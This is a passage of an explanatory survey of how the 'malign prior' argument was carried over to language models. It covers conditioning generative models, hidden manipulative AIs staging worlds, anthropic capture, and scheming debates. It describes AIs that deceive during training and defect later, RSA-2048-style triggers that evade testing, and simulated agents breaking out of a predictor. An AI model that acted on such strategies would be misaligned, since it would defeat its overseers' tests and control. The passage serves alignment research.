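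Abram Demski's *Legitimate Deliberation*, a November 2025 essay about what would make an AI's reasoning trustworthy, takes the malign prior as evidence that the choice of universal machine can matter. Demski lists many marks of good reasoning, including a prior close to the ones humans have or could justifiably endorse. Such a prior would favour the human-like reasoner in the exchange with Kosoy, but no one knows how to specify it. A commenter warned that logical reasoning can be malign in the same way, because a system that works out what hostile agents would argue may be swayed by their arguments. The commenter suggested letting one part of a system consider such ideas while keeping them away from the parts they could harm, which would not require the system to disbelieve in simulators.

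### Malign, but does it matter?

Wyeth still has many reservations. Some are familiar, such as the need for a universe with simple laws, early intelligent life and a lot of computing power. He also suspects that caring strongly about influencing other universes is a philosophical mistake. The simulators may have to coordinate with rivals they can't easily reason about, since none of them can compute the prior. The user's universe should be simple too, or the simulators will have far more candidates to simulate, and the user has to be able to work out roughly what the simulators want. He guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

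One can also accept that the prior is malign in principle but dispute how much that matters. This argument starts from the number of people who use the prior. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes 300 bits to describe our universe, another 300 to describe the simulators' universe, and 1,000 to pick out one computer from all the similar ones in ours. The honest program is then 1,300 bits long. The simulators' program needs 300 bits to describe their universe, 300 to select ours, and enough to pick out the user from everyone in our universe who uses the prior.

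With a single user, the last item adds nothing, and the simulators' program is 600 bits long, 700 bits shorter than the competing program. If all the similar computers use the prior, the last item adds 1,000 bits, which makes the simulators' program 300 bits longer than its competitor. Widespread use would therefore protect people, and making many copies of the predictor might too. But simulators can ignore trivial uses, so the first person to base a world-changing decision on the prior would still be exposed.

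The main reason not to worry is that nobody has such a predictor, and practical approximations can't run the simulators' universe. They wouldn't gain much by reasoning about the simulators in the abstract either, since it seems very hard to work out what the simulators would write without running their universe. Goal-directed agents may also arise inside a trained network, but they would arise because pursuing goals helps with the task, not because a simulated universe happened to produce them.

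Kosoy's third condition contradicts the claim about abstract reasoning. Her Holy One never simulates another universe in detail and relies on statistical estimates of what civilizations want. Some estimates of this kind seem possible. For example, if a user connected a universe-destroying bomb to one of the predictor's possible outputs, one might expect most simulators to avoid that output. It is much less clear that anyone could infer which side the simulators would favour in a territorial dispute.

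Christiano also thinks the prior's malignity is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases. The problem arises when the agents inside a prior are far more capable than the person using the prior, which he thinks designers should avoid anyway. If a predictor finds and runs a reasoner much smarter than its user, the user is making poor use of the available computing power. Kosoy replied that the predictor need only reason about the simulators, which wastes nothing. Christiano agreed that this was better, but still thought it was a bad way to learn about the world compared with learning directly what the simulators had learned.

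## How the argument was carried over to language models, 2020 to 2022

In 2020 Christiano had made much the same complaint about neural networks. He argued that fitting a network to data implicitly uses a "wrong" prior. Many functions fit the same data, and training selects one of them, such as the one gradient descent reaches most easily. A sensible person who had seen the same data would judge those functions very differently. Networks therefore need more data than they should, and they sometimes generalise in ways their designers would reject. Christiano had come to see this as a safety problem.

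### A better prior inside a worse one

Christiano's reasoning started from the universal prior. A belief can enter that prior directly, as a short program that predicts the data, or indirectly, through a program that reasons from its own prior to reach the belief. His example was a clumsy programming language, much like python^10 in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

An intelligent agent that knew nothing about its surroundings could still find better starting assumptions than "a random program produced my data". It could, for example, make something like the anthropic update and ignore hypotheses under which its choices make no difference. If a program containing such an agent is short enough, it will outweigh the direct program.

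Training a network could have a similar result. Suppose a company trains a network on forecasting questions from the past few years and then uses it to plan for the next few. Training might find a network that contains a reasoner with better starting assumptions than the training procedure has, because such a reasoner would forecast well. Many goals would give the reasoner a motive to forecast well at first, so its record would reveal little about its goal. Once it faced questions whose answers nobody could check in time, it might answer to suit that goal.

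This is a treacherous turn without most of the cosmology. The agent only has to have a goal and predict better than the process that found it. It doesn't live in another universe, guess an output channel or search for users of the universal prior.

Christiano worked out the argument in detail only for the universal prior, though he thought it applied equally well to networks. He also referred to a separate argument that a network trained to answer everyday questions would probably come to rely on an agent that reasons about how people use language. But he was unsure how serious the problem would be in practice, and claimed only that it had a reasonable chance of causing real trouble.

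His preferred remedy was to give the system the right prior from the start, so that no reasoner inside it could do better. He thought a system with a worse prior would be unstable, because training would keep moving it towards the better predictor and designers would have to keep counteracting this. Since no network can match an ideal prior exactly, he proposed that a network should do as well as its limits allow, so that it can't learn an inner prior that predictably beats its own.

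### A fault in the objective or in the model?

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) applied the malign prior argument to a concrete plan called microscope AI. Developers would train a powerful predictor and then study its internals to learn what it had discovered about the data. People would use that knowledge to make decisions, so nobody would need to build an AI that acts. Developers would use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting a network's internals, to confirm that the predictor wasn't optimizing, meaning searching for outputs that serve some goal.

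Hubinger judged microscope AI by four standards, two for its ability to compete with other ways of building AI and two for safety. The safety standards were outer alignment, meaning that a model that achieved its training objective perfectly would behave well, and inner alignment, meaning that the trained model is really pursuing that objective. If Christiano was right, perfect prediction might involve deceptive optimization, so microscope AI probably fails the outer standard. Hubinger didn't reject the plan for that reason. The argument concerns a limit no computer can reach, and he thought approximations with reasonable running times could be completely fine. Transparency tools might also catch any optimization before it did harm.

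A reader asked why this counted as an outer failure. The user wanted unbiased predictions, which would have been good, but got something that looked like a predictor until it turned out to have aims of its own. To the reader, that sounded like a fault in the model. Hubinger answered that he was asking what happens at the optimum. He thought the best possible score on a prediction objective requires something like Bayesian inference with the universal prior, so the question is whether that inference is safe. An inner failure would mean the model had fallen short of the best score.

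Better training should help if the problem is in the learned model, but if the problem is in the objective, better training brings the model closer to what developers fear.

However, Hubinger's answer depends on what "best possible" means. A model's loss is its penalty for giving low probability to the text that came next. If "best possible" means the lowest average loss on text like the training data, the best possible model gives every continuation its true probability. Such a model does not need to account for simulators in another universe unless they really are producing the text. The universal prior is the ideal for a predictor that doesn't yet know what process produces its data.

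The training data, though, barely constrain what a model predicts after a prompt unlike any text they contain. Two models could predict ordinary text equally well and still make completely different predictions after such a prompt. Most of the later debate about language models concerned prompts of this kind.

### A rule that generates agents

A predictor of human text can't entirely avoid goal-directed behaviour. Hubinger's survey points out that any model of the world that can find an agent's best action seems to have to run some kind of optimization. Such problems come up constantly in predicting text. To predict how a chess commentary continues, for example, it helps to work out which move a strong player would choose.

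In September 2022 a writer known as janus proposed describing a GPT-style base model as a simulator and the characters in its text as simulated agents, or "simulacra". On this account, the model is related to its characters much as the laws of physics are related to people. When a student fails a test, we attribute the failure to the student, although every movement of the student's pen followed from the laws of physics. In the same way, a base model can generate a villain without being villainous. It will generate the villain's defeat just as readily, and the villain disappears when the scene changes.

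janus summed this up in a thesis: a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals, and with any level of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. The training process gives some support to this. A base model's outputs don't feed back into its prompts during training, so training never rewards it for steering a text towards passages that are easier to predict. But the thesis assumes that training really did produce a model that just predicts. If gradient descent had found Christiano's inner reasoner instead, the network itself would have a goal.

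A critic objected that "simulator" suggests the wrong mechanism. Some texts contain a scrambled code followed by the message it was computed from. The writer had the message first, so a model that predicted the text by replaying the writer's actions would have to know the message before it appeared. The critic expected that models mostly predict each token by any method that works. Defenders of janus replied that the simulation steps the text forward, not the world that produced it. The model supplies the rule for getting from the text so far to the next token, and doesn't need to contain a replica of the Earth.

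Applied to the malign prior, janus's distinction moves the source of danger from the model to the prompt. In Christiano's argument, the agents are a by-product of a short program, and the user did nothing to produce them. With a simulator, the prompt determines which agents appear, so a badly chosen prompt may produce one that the user did not intend.

### A textbook from a world without AI

Conditioning means asking a predictor what follows, given some stated facts. With a language model, people usually write those facts into the prompt. *Conditioning Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) examines what people could safely get from a model that kept predicting well no matter what they conditioned it on.

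Adam Jermyn wrote the post in response to a question from Hubinger. Suppose a prompt describes Alice as the world's best researcher on AI alignment, which is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The model then produces helpful-looking answers from Alice. The same prompt and answers fit a sincere Alice, an overconfident human who got lucky, and a deceptive AI that is waiting for its chance. Adding 132 theorems that Alice has proved makes the overconfident human less likely but does nothing to rule out the deceptive AI.

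Jermyn suggested using traps to expose a hidden AI that wanted power. The prompt could describe a country whose leaders have promised full cooperation to any superhuman AI that helps them destroy another country, which would give such an AI a reason to reveal itself. Jermyn gave no reason for the leaders' promise because each added detail could make the AI suspicious. But such a trap would miss an agent that planned to nudge human culture gently over a million years, or one that was waiting for a particular rare news story.

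Jermyn therefore also proposed asking the model for the work of human researchers who had more time. In his prompt, humanity bans research on more capable machine learning in the year 2000, makes any chip with more than 10,000 transistors a controlled substance, and spends 2% of its income on alignment. These arrangements last for 2,000 years. In the year 4000, researchers publish a textbook that explains how to align a superhuman AI, with proofs. Independent researchers and proof-checking machines spend the next century verifying it. The prompt ends by introducing the textbook's contents, which the model then has to write.

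A prompt like this can contain only observations. Jermyn's examples of permissible conditions include a newspaper report that a laboratory has solved alignment and a photograph taken from 10 kilometres above New York. "Alice is not deceptive" isn't permissible, because no newspaper or camera can record it directly. Someone in that world might therefore have arranged all the evidence in the prompt about the 2,000-year ban. Jermyn had noticed this problem when discussing Alice, who could have taken over the world and corrupted the people and machines that checked her proofs.

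A comment on the post connected it to Christiano's argument. The discussion had turned to what would happen if the simulated researchers ran simulations of their own. Jermyn thought a world that outlawed simulations might have a powerful religion that distrusted computers. The commenter was nervous about "simulating unlikely counterfactuals because the solomonoff prior is malign", and suggested that the most likely world without simulations might instead be one that a deceptive AI had taken over a few years earlier. The AI would make that world behave strangely so that people like us would simulate it, which would let the AI copy itself into our world.

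The commenter's general point was that if our world would hardly ever lead to the future we ask for, most of that future's probability comes from worlds with a different past. We assume that our world is safe at present, but many of those other worlds could be dangerous.

Jermyn doubted that program lengths mattered to a model whose prior came from its training text. He also asked why a world staged by an AI should be more likely than one in which humans happened to do something odd.

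### When the staged world is more likely

Bayes' rule answers the second question, given some probabilities, which are invented here. Suppose the model assigns a probability of one in 10,000 to there being a hidden AI that wants to manipulate whoever reads the textbook. Such an AI would have a 50% chance of staging the ban and the textbook. An honest world, meaning one without such an AI, would have a one-in-a-million chance of producing them.

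Picture ten billion possible worlds in these proportions. A million of them contain a hidden AI, and 500,000 of those match the prompt. Nearly ten billion are honest, and about 10,000 of those match it. So of the 510,000 worlds that match, about 98% are staged:

(10^(−4) × 0.5) / (10^(−4) × 0.5 + 0.9999 × 10^(−6)) ≈ 0.98

The model initially assigned almost no probability to a hidden AI existing. Yet if a user asked it for the textbook fifty times, a manipulator would write about 49 of the results. This requires no bad intentions or flaw in the model, because the results follow correctly from the probabilities it assigns and the user's request.

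The conclusion depends heavily on how often hidden AIs would meet the condition. If they met it as rarely as honest worlds, once in a million, the prompt would be no evidence of manipulation, and the probability of manipulation would stay at one in 10,000. If they met it 1% of the time, manipulation would be about as likely as not. A less demanding request also lowers the probability of manipulation. If honest worlds met the condition once in a thousand, and hidden AIs still met it half the time, that probability would be just under 5%.

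An estimate of half the time is generous for such a specific scene, because the AI has to want to influence people in other possible worlds, guess roughly what they will ask for, and arrange 2,000 years of history to match. Power over the world alone doesn't make an AI likely to produce a textbook on alignment.

A critic in the same discussion doubted that the model would reason about worlds at all. The critic argued that simulating thousands of years of history would take far more computing power than anyone would use for one answer, and that the result would diverge from what would really have happened. The critic expected an advanced model to compare many partial theories, as a good scientist does. If the prompt only steered the model toward the right kind of thinking, the critic didn't see how it was any safer than asking for the textbook directly.

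Jermyn answered that he used "simulation" loosely. He imagined a model with a great deal of information about how people think, and some about the physical world, that predicted observations as if it had simulated them. On that reading the Bayesian argument still applies, because it needs only rough estimates of which kinds of world produce which kinds of text. But if the model's estimates are rough, the probability it assigns to an elaborate hidden plot may be rough too, and small errors in tiny probabilities would be enough to reverse the result.

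### Asking for less unusual futures

In July 2022 Jermyn considered a model that can't handle every condition. It might be unable to simulate a past very different from the one in its training data. If asked about a world that never industrialized, for instance, it might still describe aeroplanes in the sky because its data contained so many of them. Users would then have to restrict their conditions to events later than the training data.

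He saw two main ways a user could bring up a deceptive AI by accident. The user could ask about the distant future, when such an AI may well exist, or ask for something so unlikely that a deceptive AI becomes the best explanation, such as a perfect solution to alignment appearing next year. The 2,000-year textbook scenario bans AI to avoid the first danger, but the ban makes the second one worse.

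The safer requests in the follow-up are modest. A user could ask what an online forum for alignment research will contain in five years, or sooner if that seems risky. The prompt could mention that researchers had concentrated on some neglected topic, which would not be unusual. Or it could ask what researchers, looking back after five years, wished they had done differently. Users could run many such requests in parallel and combine the results.

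Users couldn't safely chain predictions together by giving the model its own predicted research as existing work. If a user told the model that five years of predicted research already existed today, its sudden appearance would be much stronger evidence that a powerful AI had produced it than ordinary progress over five years would be. The approach therefore suits problems that divide into separate parts better than those that need one long chain of thought, for which it works badly.

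A prompt could gain more time by describing events that delay AI. Jermyn's mild example was a United States ban on exporting the designs of machine-learning chips, which might delay the industry by a few years while it built new factories. A larger change would be a religion that valued only the products of human work and turned people away from AI research. He thought the order of these events mattered, because if the prompt began with the religion, a hidden AI might be the most likely explanation for such a strange change in human values. The religion would be less suspicious if a chip ban had already made AI unlikely in that period.

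Another difficulty was that people in the predicted world might use predictors themselves, including copies of the same model. The model would then be predicting the effects of its own predictions, and might settle on a self-fulfilling one. A prompt could say that nobody ever consults a predictor, but people obviously would, and such an unlikely condition makes a hidden AI more probable.

### A budget for improbability

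*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (Lucassen and Hubinger, 2022) tries to determine how unlikely a condition can safely be. James Lucassen and Hubinger assumed that a manipulative AI could foresee what users would condition on and make it happen with a probability of nearly 1. If honest worlds meet a condition with probability x, conditioning on it multiplies the odds of manipulation by about 1/x. A condition that honest worlds meet one time in a thousand therefore makes manipulation about a thousand times more likely relative to the honest explanation.

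They also gave reasons why the AI might do this. It might suspect it was in a simulation, even if its world seemed real. It might cooperate with AIs in other worlds that it could never contact, which is the acausal trade that Xu described among civilizations. Or it might reason as in counterfactual mugging, a puzzle from decision theory in which a stranger tosses a coin and asks you to pay after you lose. If you had won, the stranger would have given you a large prize, but only if you were the kind of person who pays after losing. An AI that reasons this way might give up a small amount of resources in a world it controls to gain influence in worlds where it was never built. If it controlled whole galaxies, a thousand years of fake research would use only a small share of its resources.

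Despite these assumptions, Lucassen and Hubinger judged the risk at the time to be very low because nobody was using models in this way. That estimate would not apply to anyone who started, and they assumed that reading the output of a single manipulated simulation would be fatal. They suggested that, with the risk so low, it might be worth accepting a little more of it if doing so greatly reduced a larger danger, such as failing to solve alignment before advanced AI arrived.

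An example shows why this looked attractive. Suppose a research plan has a 10% chance of working in reality, and the model assigns a 1% chance to a hidden manipulative AI. A user asks for a world in which the plan worked and copies the results. The 10% now matters much less, because the model skips the worlds where the plan failed. Worlds without a manipulator make up 0.099 / (0.099 + 0.01), or about 91%, of those that match. If the model instead assigned a 50% chance to a manipulator, that share would be about 9%, and the user would do slightly better to carry out the plan for real. The comparison assumes that no such AI is already at work in the user's own world.

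Their rule sets the limit by multiplying the model's prior odds that a manipulative AI exists by the odds that some other method succeeds. Under this rule, nobody should condition on an event less likely than the limit. If the odds of a manipulative AI are 1 to 10,000 and another method has a 20% chance of success (odds of 1 to 4), the limit is 1 in 40,000. At that limit, the simulation has a 20% chance of being honest, which equals the other method's chance of success. They did not recommend going anywhere near the limit, because a user would need extraordinary confidence in all the estimates.

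They assumed that the model can't consider the possibility that aliens are simulating its whole world. They said this was to avoid simulated consequentialists, the agents in Christiano's original argument. The manipulator in their argument is instead an AI that people on Earth might have built, in a version of our own world.

### Does the manipulator know what to stage?

A commenter who reread the post noted that much depends on the AI meeting any condition with near certainty. If the AI has to guess the condition and guesses correctly with probability p, the odds of manipulation are multiplied by p/x rather than 1/x, and p/x could be less than 1. The commenter proposed making p small on purpose. A user could draw up ten equally good conditions and choose one at random, so that the AI would be right at most a tenth of the time. Or a thousand weather patterns might each push a simulated country's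 politics in a useful direction, and the user could pick any of them.

A reply showed why choosing the event at random may gain nothing over setting a weaker condition. In its example, four useful events can't happen together, and each has a probability of 1/8. The user picks one at random and conditions on it. In an honest world, that event happens with probability 1/8. A hidden AI that knows the list but not the choice produces it with probability 1/4, so the odds of manipulation double. The odds also double if the user conditions on the statement that one of the four events happens, because this is true half the time in an honest world and always true with the AI.

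The same holds for the invented textbook if there are a thousand versions that can't occur together, each as unlikely as the original. A hidden AI that always staged a version chosen at random would match a particular one once in a thousand worlds, so the probability of manipulation would be about 9%. The user would get the same 9% by asking for any of the thousand.

The commenter accepted the example but wanted a proof before giving up on randomizing, since more complicated cases might behave differently. The exchange doesn't refute the original point that a manipulator gains much less from an unlikely condition if it can't foresee a user's list at all. Lucassen and Hubinger ruled that case out by assumption. Whether a hidden AI could foresee the list depends on how predictable the users are and how much the AI knows about people who may exist only in some other version of history.

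The risk of running several simulations depends on how the model assigns probability to its world containing a hidden AI. If it gives some probability to both possibilities, each run carries a separate risk, and a 2% risk per run leads to one manipulated result in every fifty runs on average. If it assigns all the probability to one answer, every run comes out the same way, so extra runs add no danger, even when users don't know the answer. Lucassen and Hubinger noted that a manipulative AI would have a reason to keep evidence of itself off the internet. The model would then still give some probability to both possibilities, and users who ran many simulations would eventually get a manipulated result.

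### The 2023 paper

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) combined these ideas and treated a language model as a predictor of what a camera will record, as in Christiano's 2016 example. For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process that turns events in the world into training text, in which people write things, websites publish them, and developers collect and filter the pages. A prompt serves as evidence that the camera has recorded certain words, and the model infers which states of the world would best explain them.

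The paper also gives a small piece of evidence that real models treat an AI as a possible author. A version of GPT-3.5 continued an article on the future of AI and ended it by saying that an AI had written it. This evidence is weak because OpenAI had trained the model to follow instructions, which may have encouraged it to describe itself as an AI, and because the model supplied a human name, Sophia, when the line about authorship came at the start of the article. Chess gives a stronger reason to expect the effect. In 1990 an exceptionally strong game most likely came from a pair of exceptional humans, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. Similarly, as AI improves, asking a model for better work makes an AI author more likely.

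A model could imitate a malign superintelligence without any example of one in its training text, as long as it understands that one could exist and what it might want. The model doesn't have to be superintelligent itself. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human alignment researcher doing their best to act exactly as a malign superintelligence would. Nobody should trust that person's advice, even though the imitation would be imperfect.

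#### A floor that prompts cannot lower

A prompt can make new AIs less likely. Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on a disaster that destroys chip factories, a catastrophic solar flare, or even a nuclear war that enough safety researchers survive to continue their work. But none of these events removes an AI that already exists and can fake whatever the prompt describes. The probability that the model assigns to such an AI therefore limits how unlikely a condition can be before the fake becomes more likely than the real event. If that probability is one in a thousand, a condition that occurs less than once in a thousand worlds without such an AI will produce the fake more often than not.

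A footnote in the paper relaxes the assumption that the commenter had questioned. If the AI isn't certain to match the condition, the floor falls in proportion to its chance of doing so. In this example, a one-in-a-hundred chance would lower the floor to one in 100,000.

The floor applies to the model's probability estimates, which may differ from the user's. A user might think nuclear war fairly likely, while the model might have learned enough about international politics to consider it almost impossible. The user would then go below the floor without realizing it.

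The paper's other proposals also have drawbacks. Training only on old data would set the floor at the level that seemed right before anyone was close to building powerful AI, but the model would learn less. Removing all AI-written text from the training data might teach the model that its camera never records the work of AIs, but a hidden AI could get around this by manipulating humans into writing what it wanted. The simplest proposal is to ask the model only for work that humans could plausibly have produced, which gives up any ability beyond that.

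Hubinger and colleagues found it discouraging that predictions of the future are safe only when the future is unlikely to contain malign AIs. A method that works only when things were going to turn out well anyway doesn't reduce the overall risk. They still thought careful conditioning was the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models, because they considered prediction a simple objective and knew of no kind of model whose inner alignment would be easier to achieve.

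The danger could also be smaller than the Bayesian example suggests. A model conditioned on excellent alignment research existing today might predict a world in which the field had advanced further. The honest explanation would then no longer be a one-in-a-million accident. The paper mentions in a footnote that this could limit how strange the predictions become. It affects the number the argument depends on most, the probability that an honest world meets the condition, which nobody had measured for any model.

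#### The simulators return

A separate part of the paper returns to the agents that Lucassen and Hubinger had set aside. The model might come to believe that its training data were produced in a simulation. It could then predict that the simulators will suddenly interfere, and a future malign AI could control those predictions by running many simulations of the model. The paper calls this anthropic capture.

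Whether the argument applies to a language model depends on how the model represents the source of its data. The model might have learned that its data come from one particular physical process, the collection of text from the internet on Earth. Simulated text would then be irrelevant, because a different process collected it. Or the model might treat the source as unknown and consider every process that could have produced the data. Hubinger and colleagues point out that Solomonoff induction works in the second way, which is why the agents in Christiano's argument can influence its predictions.

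Careful prompts can't remove this danger, since anything a prompt describes could also happen in a simulation. An unlikely condition can make it worse. If the prompt reports a very lucky result from a random number generator, for example, the model may assign more probability to a world that someone arranged. Asking about an earlier time can avoid a hidden AI's influence, but it doesn't protect against simulators.

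The paper considers two reasons for hope. The first is that thinking about simulations doesn't improve a model's score in training, so the model may never devote any capacity to it. But if the model learned a very general method of searching for explanations, that search would include the simulation hypothesis. The second is that a model might refuse to be influenced, as a person might refuse to give in to blackmail, but that seems to require something more like an agent than a pure predictor. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that confidence on this point would probably require some way of looking inside the model.

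The agents, their channel and their motive all changed as the argument moved from the universal prior to language models:

| | Universal prior (2016) | Hidden AI (2022) | Anthropic capture (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whose agents** | Civilizations in other universes with simple laws | A misaligned AI in the world that the prompt describes | Whoever simulates the model, such as a future malign AI |
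| **Channel** | The part of their universe that a program reads as its prediction | Staged events that match the prompt, then the text the user asked for | Simulated data that the model can't tell from its real training data |
| **Motive** | To change important decisions made with the prior | To gain influence in worlds it doesn't control | To control the model's predictions |
| **Source of their weight** | A short program and the anthropic update | A condition that honest worlds rarely meet | A high prior belief in simulations, or a suspiciously unlikely condition |

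## Does a trained network resemble the ideal predictor?

The arguments about hidden AIs and anthropic capture assume that a language model weighs possible explanations of its data, much as Solomonoff induction does. A real network might not do this, or it might give the most weight to different explanations than the universal prior does.

### Which explanations does a network favour?

In the discussion of *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn doubted that program length mattered to a language model. He called a preference for short descriptions a very uninformed prior, and saw no reason for a model trained on an enormous amount of text to favor them over whatever that text makes likely.

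He is right when hypotheses differ in how well they predict the text. Suppose one hypothesis is 1,000 bits longer than another but predicts each token better by a thousandth of a bit. The longer hypothesis makes up the difference after a million tokens and is ahead by about a billion bits after a trillion.

The agents in Christiano's argument, however, predict just as well as the honest hypothesis until an important decision arrives. Until then, more text doesn't change the relative probability of the two, so something other than the text has to favour one of them. Every learner has a bias of this kind, because any finite amount of data fits countless rules that make different predictions about what comes next. To complete his reply, Jermyn would have to show that the bias built into network training doesn't favour manipulators.

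In her review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Kosoy argues that any powerful agent needs a bias towards simple explanations, so the attack could also apply to neural networks. But a network's measure of simplicity may be very different from program length. "Run this cellular automaton for 10^100 steps and read one cell" is a very short program, and no network anyone could build could run it. Kosoy would have to show that manipulators are still simple by the network's measure. Her story about the Holy One suggests how they might be, but it requires a network that tries to explain why it receives its particular inputs and can reason well about other universes.

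In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) object to most talk of simplicity in this debate. They focus on scheming, in which an AI pretends to share people's aims while planning to pursue its own. If "simple" means "short in a language that gives likely hypotheses short descriptions", then it is another word for "likely", and our intuitions about simplicity can't tell us what is likely. If "simple" means whatever network training favours, they think the evidence counts against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, but a treacherous turn is a drastic change in behaviour in response to a subtle cue. Deep networks also behave like collections of shallower ones, which Belrose and Pope think would struggle with the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to need.

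Neither point is decisive, because language models already respond sharply to small changes, such as the word "not" in a question, and a model that writes out its reasoning can build a long chain from shallow steps. Belrose and Pope also say that neural networks "look nothing like" Solomonoff induction. They prefer to compare networks with the brain's language area, which doesn't pretend to model language in pursuit of a hidden objective. This is also an argument by analogy, though it compares networks with a real system rather than an idealized one.

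### Running an agent and guessing what it would do

The commenter on Jermyn's post who doubted that a model would reason about whole worlds cited AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape directly, without simulating the folding. The commenter considered simulation a brute-force method, and asked whether a model writing the textbook from the year 4000 would simulate economies, people, cells or molecules, and whether it would start at the dawn of history, in 2000, or when a researcher near the end has the crucial idea. The commenter also couldn't see how a model would choose starting conditions that led to the world in the prompt.

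Jermyn's answer, that the model only has to predict as if it had run a simulation, depends on the difference between running an agent and estimating what it would do. Running an agent means carrying out, step by step, the computations that make up its thinking, while estimating its behaviour takes only some facts about what it wants and can do. A shopkeeper doesn't need to reproduce anything that happens in a burglar's brain to predict that the burglar will take the cash and leave the receipts.

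An agent can manipulate a network that only estimates the agent's behavior. Suppose a network infers that someone has staged its inputs to get the user to buy shares in a certain company. The network forecasts that the shares will rise, because it predicts that the staged data will show this. The manipulator gets the forecast it wanted without the network having simulated its mind. Kosoy relied on this when she told Christiano that a predictor need only reason about its attackers. An agent that knows predictors reason this way gains influence by being easy to predict.

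But the manipulator can control only what the network can work out. The network can give the "yes" or "no" forecast the manipulator wants by making one correct guess, but a textbook with a subtle, deliberate flaw requires someone to invent the flaw. If the network has to invent it, the flaw will be no cleverer than the network. Uncertainty about the manipulator's motives also weakens the effect. If the honest forecast is 50%, and the network thinks there is a 50% chance that its data are staged and, if they are, a 60% chance that the stagers want "yes", its forecast rises only to 55%.

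Because its computation is limited, a network can realistically only make estimates. A standard language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token, however hard the question is. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more, but still far too little to simulate a universe until life evolves. The literal version of Christiano's 2016 argument requires such a simulation, so it cannot apply to any network.

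Deception takes more computation than honesty, so limited computation is also evidence against deception more generally. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepted this point in a discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, but thought the evidence might be extremely weak.

Some versions of the argument don't require a network to resemble Solomonoff induction. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* treats the universal prior as a replaceable part of Christiano's case, as in the story of the Oracle that expects to be in a simulation. Applying that version to a network would require showing that the network could come to believe it was in a simulation and that this belief would change its forecasts.

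### The RSA-2048 dilemma

RSA-2048 is a published number of 617 digits, made by multiplying two secret prime numbers. Finding the primes would take an enormous amount of computing, but anyone who has them can check them almost instantly. To show a limit of testing, Christiano imagined a model that behaves well until it sees the two primes and then behaves badly. Testers who can't factor the number can't trigger the bad behaviour, even if they know exactly what the trigger is.

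A commenter on *Conditioning Generative Models* applied this to Jermyn's traps, which place a simulated AI in a world where it would be safe to reveal its real aims. If the model simulates that world in detail with limited compute, the results of very large computations will appear less often there than in reality. The model can't convincingly give the AI a supercomputer, because it would have to do the supercomputer's computations itself. An AI that waited for proof of a very large computation before revealing its aims would therefore behave well in every test.

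If the model reasons abstractly instead, it can skip the computation and predict what the AI would do on seeing the primes. But the training text contains no such event, so the prediction depends on how the model generalizes. The commenter thought that getting it to generalize in ways people would approve of would require solving several hard alignment problems first.

Jermyn replied that the AI in this example hasn't noticed that it is in a simulation, and only has a trigger that doesn't occur in the test, like an AI that waits for one particular news story. This is a fair description of Christiano's model. But an AI that suspected it was being tested could also use large computations as a general sign that it is in the real world, and then the problem wouldn't be limited to one unlucky trigger.

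Testers who can edit the network could also try to find the instruction "if you see the primes, misbehave" and change it to "misbehave". That might work if the instruction is easy to find, but a network could contain it in a tangled form. Checking whether two circuits compute the same thing takes a lot of computation in general.

The same choice affects the argument for a malign language model. A network that reasons abstractly doesn't need the compute to run universes, but its beliefs about manipulators are then also untested extrapolations. They might be malign, or they might be badly wrong in a way that helps nobody.

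### Copying someone else's malign predictor

A forum post from December 2022 argued that a language model could pick up the errors of a malign predictor without containing any manipulators. In its example, Alice finds a box with a big red button and suspects that the box makes ice cream, when in fact it would release gremlins. She gives everything she knows to a Solomonoff predictor and asks whether the box makes ice cream.

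Some of the predictor's programs simulate universes that already contain gremlins. These gremlins want Alice to press the button, so they send a simulated Alice a box that really makes ice cream. The answer to her question in those programs is "yes". This raises the predictor's forecast, so the real Alice may press the button.

The post conceded that the effect from a long program would be tiny and that nobody can build a Solomonoff predictor. It then described a similar machine that simulates every possible world. The machine counts the worlds that match Alice's facts and reports the fraction in which the box makes ice cream. The gremlins could affect this machine through three kinds of "leak":

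- At level 1, they stay inside their simulation and change the count by what they do there, as in Christiano's argument.
- At level 2, they break out into the machine's software and set the answer to 99%.
- At level 3, they get out of the machine altogether, perhaps through an internet connection or by persuading Alice to press the button.

Suppose Alice asks a language model instead. It might estimate how many worlds contain an ice-cream maker, which seems safe. Or it might have learned to estimate what the world-simulating machine would answer. If it predicts that gremlins would have taken over the machine's software, it will answer 99%. It would reach that answer by the same reasoning as someone who has read Christiano's post, without simulating a gremlin or doing any impossible computation. The forum post describes "simulator" and "simulator of a simulator" as equally valid things for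 a model to learn from its training data.

The hypotheses that people wrote the training text and that a world-simulating machine produced it are equally valid only in the sense that both could fit the data. People wrote most of the text without such a machine. A model that predicted text by working out what the machine would output would have to model people as well as the machine, including how it could fail or be manipulated. The extra modelling wouldn't improve its predictions, so training wouldn't reward it.

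A small tendency to imitate the machine would also do little harm. If the direct answer is 10% and the model gives 1% weight to the machine's answer of 99%, its forecast rises only to about 11%. The machine's answer would need about 45% of the weight to push the forecast past 50%.

The argument works better when a manipulated predictor is part of what the model has to predict. A user might ask what a Solomonoff predictor would say, and a malign answer could be correct. Or the training data might contain many forecasts from a system that someone had manipulated. The model would then learn to reproduce the errors as it would any other regular feature of the text, without needing to model whoever caused them.

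### Counting the ways to go wrong

Arguments for expecting deceptive AI often rest on counting possible goals. Many goals would make an AI a schemer, meaning that it behaves well during training to gain power later. Relatively few are the goals its designers wanted, so training seems likely to produce a schemer. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, set out a version of this counting argument in a report on scheming.

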